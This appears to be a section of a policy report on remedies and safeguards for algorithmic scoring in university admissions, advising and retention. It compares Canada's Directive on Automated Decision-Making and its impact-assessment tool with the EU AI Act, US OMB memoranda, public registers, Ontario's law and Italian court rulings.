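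In Michigan, the main failure was the removal of human checks. From 2013 to 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a new computer system to accuse people of fraud and penalize them without staff review. The state later re-examined its decisions and found errors in about 85 percent of roughly 40,000 fully automated fraud findings and 44 percent of about 22,600 findings with some human involvement. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so human involvement may not explain the whole gap. An error rate of 44 percent is also still very high, so putting some staff back wouldn't have been enough.

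### Remedies for a whole group

| Remedy | Where it helped | Main limit | Can a university start it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | DUO stopped using the score in June 2023 | Past decisions stay in force | Yes |
| Mass correction | England raised grades within four days; DUO is reversing about 10,000 penalties | May come too late to restore a place | Yes |
| Regulator's order | Norway's draft order preceded the IB's adjustment | The regulator must have jurisdiction and act in time | No, but it can report the problem |
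| Inquiry | Dutch researchers found where the bias arose; an Australian royal commission exposed the decisions behind Robodebt | Doesn't itself pay or reinstate anyone | Yes, though it can't compel a vendor to answer |
| Group litigation | Robodebt victims won compensation; Michigan agreed to pay US$20 million | Slow, and claimants need lawyers | No, but it can offer redress before anyone sues |

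Suspension and mass correction are the most useful for a university because it can do both within days. It can stop using a score without proving bad intent or knowing exactly how many students the error affected. Switching off early-alert software, though, could leave struggling students without a call, so advisers would need another way to choose whom to contact, such as recent absences.

To correct the error for everyone, the university needs the old scores and the data behind them. It can then run the corrected rule on all 20,000 applicants instead of only the 20 who appealed. It would probably need far fewer than 400 extra places. If the university normally admits 10 percent of applicants and the affected group is typical, about 40 would have got in with the right score. It could offer those applicants a place that year or a guaranteed one the next, without withdrawing offers from people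 who benefited from the error.

When an appeals officer confirms one scoring error, the next step should be to search for everyone affected by the same cause, and to hold back further decisions based on that score until the search is finished. The officer also needs the authority to start this process. England's government abandoned its algorithm's grades after only four days, but by then other students had taken some of the university places that affected students had lost.

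## Safeguards used for other public-sector algorithms

Suspending an algorithm or correcting its decisions in bulk happens after students have lost something. Governments that use algorithms for benefits, visas and taxes have also written safeguards that apply earlier, such as scored questionnaires, public registers and limits on secrecy. Few of these rules bind universities, but a university could adopt the parts that suit it. Canada's rules are among the most detailed.

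### What Canada's directive covers

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* governs the federal government's use of automation in administrative decisions, meaning official decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It applies to technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", so it covers decision support as well as automated decisions.

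Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers, for example, systems that give an officer a score before a decision, triage cases by machine-generated criteria, or filter résumés. The system doesn't have to use AI. Rules that staff devised from their own experience count, but a rule that only applies a law, such as a minimum age, doesn't. A system like the Dutch student-finance score, which anyone could calculate by hand, would probably be in scope.

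The directive binds about 97 federal institutions, but no universities. Some large agencies are also exempt, including the tax authority. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees government administration, can impose consequences for non-compliance, and its secretariat monitors departments. A person who loses a benefit gets information about existing ways to appeal, but the directive doesn't create new ones.

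The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended the rules to hiring and other internal services, and required departments to publish their assessments before launch. Another revision followed in 2025. Existing systems had until June 24, 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting a US risk framework to Canada.

### How the questionnaire sets the level

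The central duty is an impact assessment, a structured review of a system's likely effects and safeguards. Departments complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when they publish the result. The score comes from three steps:

1. Answers to 65 questions about risk add up to a raw score of at most 169.
2. Answers to 41 questions about safeguards add up to at most 77. If a department gets at least 80 percent of these points, which means 62, it deducts 15 percent from the raw score.
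3. The result, as a percentage of 169, gives the level. Level I (little or no impact) runs to 25 percent, Level II (moderate) to 50, Level III (high) to 75 and Level IV (very high) to 100.

A raw score of 90 is 53 percent, which puts the system at Level III. With 62 points for safeguards, the score falls to 76.5, or 45 percent, and the system moves to Level II. With 61 points, it stays at Level III.

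Under these weights, questions about the type of decision and its impact on people carry at most 60 points between them, or 36 percent of the maximum score. A system with the worst possible answers to those questions would therefore stay in Level II unless it also scored badly in other areas, such as its data or its algorithm.

The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. A college that never found out how its vendor built a model could get a lower risk score than one that asked and got a worrying reply.

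### Duties at each level

The table summarises the main duties in the 2023 version of the directive.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review, published before launch | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Notice to people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | As Level III |
| Explanation | General and published | Also an individual one with any refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
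| Analysis of effects by gender and other characteristics | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human role | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

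At every level, departments must also test for bias, monitor results, take legal advice and report on how well the system works. If they buy proprietary software, the government must keep the right to test it and to let outsiders audit it.

The review numbers still apply, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The other duties have been moving towards more protection at the lower levels. The government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft for the 2025 revision, proposed notice and training even at Level I. It also proposed that staff be able to override any system, and that departments record complaints and overrides and use them to find problems.

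### An essay scorer and an early alert

Suppose a Canadian university assesses two systems as if the directive applied. One is an essay scorer used alongside a human reader, as at Virginia Tech. The other is a risk score that triggers early alerts to advisers. The scores below are rough estimates for illustration, because the real tool assigns points to each answer.

| Area | Maximum | Essay scorer | Early alert |
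|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 | 10 |
| System | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Impact | 52 | 30 | 15 |
| Data | 55 | 28 | 27 |
| Total | 169 | 91 (54%) | 70 (41%) |
| Level | | III | II |

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains the tool's questions. The essay scorer gains points because it makes assessments that need judgement, analyses free text, and is hard to explain. Its effects can last for years and are hard to reverse once the class is full. The list of decision types includes employment, immigration and social assistance but not education, so the university would have to choose "Other".

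The essay scorer is close to Level II, which it would reach with seven fewer points or with 62 points for safeguards. Under the 2023 rules, the university would then no longer need approval from its head or a guarantee that a person makes the final decision.

Even at Level III, that guarantee might change little at Virginia Tech, where people already make the final admission decisions. The AI score could still determine whether a second person reads an essay. The expert review and the explanation would achieve more. Under the 2024 draft, a rejected applicant would learn the main factors behind the system's output and how officers used it.

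Whether the early alert falls under the directive is less clear. Choosing whom to call may not be an administrative decision, because a phone call takes nothing away from a student, but choosing who gets one of 50 mentoring places probably is. The scope guide encourages departments to consider complying voluntarily when a system falls outside the directive, and a university could do the same.

One question is how much harm people could suffer if the system wrongly includes or overlooks them. This is very relevant to early alerts, because the model overlooked Sam, a struggling student it rated as safe. Other questions cover whether the algorithm uses protected characteristics, such as race, and whether other inputs could stand in for them. At Level II, the university would also tell students that it scores them. But Sam wouldn't get an individual explanation, because departments owe one only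 after refusing a benefit or service or taking regulatory action.

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) describes a federal triage model for employment insurance that looks for cases where a recalculation won't change anything, so that officers can spend their time on others. The Government of Canada's published assessment, made with an older version of the tool, gave the model a raw score of only 30 and Level I, so it needed neither peer review nor notice. A claimant whose case the model wrongly sets aside is in much the same position as Sam, although the department planned random manual checks that might find the error.

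### What the EU's AI Act asks of universities

Canada's directive scores each system, whereas the EU's AI Act starts from a list of high-risk uses that includes admissions. Universities will have new duties as deployers of those systems from December 2027, after the postponement that Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* (2026) describes. The main ones are:

- Oversight: give the job to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.
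- Logs: keep the system's automatic records for at least six months, as far as the university controls them.
- Notice: tell people that the university uses the system to make decisions about them or to help make them.
- Fundamental-rights assessment: before first use, describe how the university will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The university sends the results to a national authority.
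- Registration: record the use in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment.

National market surveillance authorities enforce these duties. Private universities must also provide oversight, logs and notice. The fundamental-rights assessment covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, and the Act's preamble gives education as an example of such a service. Only public authorities have to register their use. Of the frameworks in this section, only the Act will clearly bind many private universities.

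The Act doesn't require an outside expert to review the university's assessment. A university can also rely on an earlier assessment that it or the provider made for a similar case. Reusing the provider's assessment saves work when 50 universities use the same essay scorer, but the provider can't know how many advisers each university has or which files its officers leave unread.

### Two American memoranda

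The US government has similar rules for its own agencies. An April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, covers "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety.

Agencies must test such systems before use, write an impact assessment, monitor results, train staff, provide human oversight, seek feedback from users and the public, and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to comply and must stop using any systems that don't comply. Each agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers, so much of the enforcement is internal. A score that leaves 300 applications unread would be a principal basis for admission, but an essay score that is one small part of an application probably wouldn't be.

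The 2025 memorandum replaced one from March 2024 that listed uses agencies should presume to affect people's rights. In education, these included influencing admissions, projecting students' progress or outcomes, detecting cheating, and determining access to programmes or eligibility for student aid. The 2025 list has no separate entry for education. A university deciding which systems to assess could still start with the 2024 list, which covers nearly every use discussed here.

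Neither memorandum bound universities in general. They could apply to the few colleges that federal agencies run themselves, such as the military academies.

### Registers with gaps

A public register lets outsiders find out that a system exists. In the UK, government departments and some other central public bodies must publish a record for any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that interacts with the public directly. Each record has a short summary and a longer section on matters such as the supplier, the data and the role of staff. Universities don't have to publish these records, though they could use the same template.

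The requirement is government policy, but no regulator enforces it, and departments were slow to comply. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025, almost a year after the government made them mandatory for departments.

Canada's first federal AI register, published in November 2025, was much larger. Das and colleagues analysed all 409 systems in it, which came from 42 organisations. The government has more than 200 departments and agencies, but some of the others may not use AI, so the difference doesn't measure how many failed to report.

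The register's contents are more worrying than the number of organisations. About a quarter of the entries didn't specify what data the system used, and few explained how staff learned to interpret the output or notice failures. The entries gave much more space to technical features and expected efficiency gains. Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability". They studied only the entries, so departments may train their staff better than the entries show.

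A student reading a similar university register might learn that the advising office uses a risk score, but not what advisers do with it or how to object. A better entry would give the cut-off score, the number of students above and below it last year, and the name of a person required to answer questions.

### Ontario's unfinished law

Ontario passed a law on AI in the public sector in November 2024, as part of a bill that also covered cybersecurity. The law uses the province's freedom-of-information laws to define the public sector, and those laws cover publicly funded universities and colleges. It can therefore apply to institutions like the college with the red, yellow and green ratings.

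The AI sections would require organisations to tell the public about their use of AI, set up an accountability framework, manage risks and provide human oversight. Regulations would determine which bodies and uses these duties cover, along with most of the detail. In January 2025, the province brought parts of the law into force, including the cybersecurity provisions but not those on AI. Universities will have no duties under the AI sections until the cabinet brings those sections into force and makes the regulations.

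The same bill changed Ontario's freedom-of-information law, and those changes already affect universities. Since July 2025, institutions have generally had to assess privacy risks before collecting personal information. This requirement could apply to a new risk score that needs new data, but institutions wouldn't have to check whether the score is accurate or helps anyone as part of the assessment.

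### Italian teachers and the right to understand

In Italy, judges established the safeguards. After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign thousands of teachers to posts around the country. Some were sent far from home, and nobody could tell them why posts they had wanted went to lower-ranked colleagues.

The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for teachers in several cases in 2019. It accepted that public bodies may use algorithms, but set three conditions:

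- People must be able to find out that an algorithm was involved and understand how it worked, including who built it, what data it used and what it gave priority to. Judges must be able to review it, and a supplier can't refuse by pleading confidentiality.
- The algorithm can't be the only decision-maker. A person must be able to check its result and confirm or reject it.
- The public body must prevent discrimination, including by correcting inaccurate data.

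Administrative courts enforce these principles when someone sues, which gives applicants to state universities a remedy that Canada's directive doesn't. Lawmakers added the principles to the public procurement code in 2023, and a 2025 AI law makes a person solely responsible for official decisions that use AI. It is less clear whether the principles cover private universities, because they come from the law on public administration.

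The first condition goes further than the French ruling on Parcoursup, which required universities to publish their criteria but not their formulas. Lina, the applicant whom a university narrowly rejected, could ask an Italian court to examine the formula.

### Where universities differ

A benefits office applies rules from a law, so a reviewer can usually tell whether a refusal was wrong, and paying one person doesn't reduce what others get. A selective university has more good applicants than places, and no rule identifies the best of them. It can test an admission score against officers' past choices, but this only measures how closely the score matches those choices. Checking the grades behind the score and testing whether a better score gets an applicant in both transfer well to admissions because they concern facts. The Italian teachers also competed for scarce posts, but the court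 could compare the results with their official ranking. A similar comparison is possible at a university that admits by a published formula, but not at one that reads each application as a whole.

Academic freedom affects who should approve a system. In 1957, US Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter listed deciding "who may be admitted to study" as one of a university's four essential freedoms. If a country copied Canada's Level IV rule directly, a government body would have to approve an admissions model, which would also mean approving the university's idea of a good student. An academic senate could approve the model instead. But academic freedom is a poor reason to refuse testing, because an outside expert can report that an update lowered international applicants' scores without telling the university whom to admit.

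Universities have plenty of suitable experts, and Canada's guide accepts faculty as reviewers. But the guide treats institutional affiliation as a possible conflict of interest, so a university that used its own faculty could have one. It also warns against two organisations reviewing each other's systems. A university could avoid both problems by joining a pool in which university A reviews B's systems, B reviews C's and C reviews A's.

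These safeguards are harder to extend to private universities because the Canadian, American and Italian rules rest on duties that governments owe the public. Private universities outside the EU could mostly choose whether to adopt them, though a public funder could make them a condition of grants. A university could also write notice and appeal rights into its student handbook, which a US court may enforce as a contract, but this does little for applicants.

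The most useful Canadian rule for software that universities buy is the right to test it and bring in outside auditors. Colleges that negotiate for this right together could also share part of an assessment, with one team answering the questions about the model and its training data. Each college would still need to answer the questions about its own threshold, staff and students.

A university would have to fit peer review around the academic year. Canada's guide suggests allowing one to three months for a review, so if applications arrive from October, the university would need to start by about June to leave time for changes. It could then keep the same model until it has sent all its offers, so that it scores early and late applicants in the same way. Canada also treats a pilot as live use if it affects real people, which makes sense for universities too, because an applicant may have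 only one chance.

The EU's six-month minimum for logs is too short for a university, because complaints to bodies such as the OIA can arrive later than that. The university should therefore keep each score and its inputs until the last deadline for complaints has passed. Checking a retention model's predictions can also take more than six months, since students scored in October may not leave until the following summer.

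### Whether assessments become paperwork

Impact assessments may just produce documents that let a university do what it already planned. Canada's questionnaire raises this concern because departments answer the questions themselves, and many of the safeguards are only promises during the design phase. Other safeguards concern only whether a process exists, so a department can get credit for recording overrides even if nobody reads the record.

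A more serious gap is that Level I systems don't need a peer reviewer. A peer reviewer's first job is to confirm the answers used to set the impact level, and the review should pause if they're wrong. A department that underestimates the risk enough to reach Level I therefore avoids the check most likely to catch the mistake.

The World Privacy Forum (2024) warns that ratings from such tools can themselves create risks if people make errors or misinterpret them. A committee might read "Level II" as proof that an essay scorer is safe, although the level mainly determines which precautions apply. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* contained proposals to increase and verify departments' compliance, which suggests that the government also saw room for improvement.

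Careful analysis doesn't guarantee a good decision. Ofqual tested its 2020 grading model for bias and documented how it worked, but the government still had to abandon the grades it produced.

But these arguments support improving assessments rather than dropping them. A published answer gives students, journalists and complaints bodies a specific claim to check. If a university says it tested whether its score relies on proxies for race, they can ask for the result. Answering the questions can also reveal a problem while it is still easy to fix. An adviser who has to estimate the harm to overlooked students may point out that nobody contacts those students.

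A university can make an assessment less likely to become a formality by setting conditions for when it will stop using a system. Before launch, it might decide to stop using an essay scorer if a second human reader disagrees with the first in more than 10 percent of the cases where the AI agreed with the first. After the admissions cycle, it would publish the actual figure and keep using the scorer only if the figure was within that limit. An outside expert could also re-score a random tenth of the systems that the university had placed at the lowest level.

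The full procedure would be excessive for a library reminder, and staff who had to complete a long form for every small tool would learn to copy old answers. Staff could first screen each system by asking whether it could cause a student to lose a place, money, a course or help they need. If so, the safeguards below are worth considering.

| Safeguard | Admissions | Advising | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
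| Scored impact assessment (Canada) | Good fit, with education added as a decision type | Useful if the system steers students away from a course or major | Good fit, if it includes an estimate of how many struggling students the model misses |
| Published expert review (Canada) | Good fit; finish before applications open | Universities using the same software can share one | Can also be shared, but each university needs its own test data |
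| Human decision-maker (Canada, EU, Italy) | Works only if someone reads the file before a refusal | Usually present already; add an opinion from someone who hasn't seen the score | Does nothing for students without an alert; call a random sample of them |
| Notice and explanation (Canada, EU) | Good fit; include the cut-off and how officers used the score | Tell students when an adviser can see a score | Tell everyone scored, including students rated as safe |
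| Access to the method (Italy) | Good fit for formulas; an auditor can examine features that applicants could game | Show which grades or courses led to a recommendation | Show which facts raised the score, and which of them the student can change |
| Public register (UK, Canada, EU) | Good fit; list the share of files nobody read | List what the system recommends and who can change its settings | List the cut-off and what an alert triggers |
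| Stored logs (EU) | Keep until complaint deadlines pass | Keep until the student graduates or leaves | Keep until the university knows who left |
| Right to test bought software (Canada) | Essential; test before each cycle | Essential; test whether groups get different recommendations | Essential; test missed cases by group |
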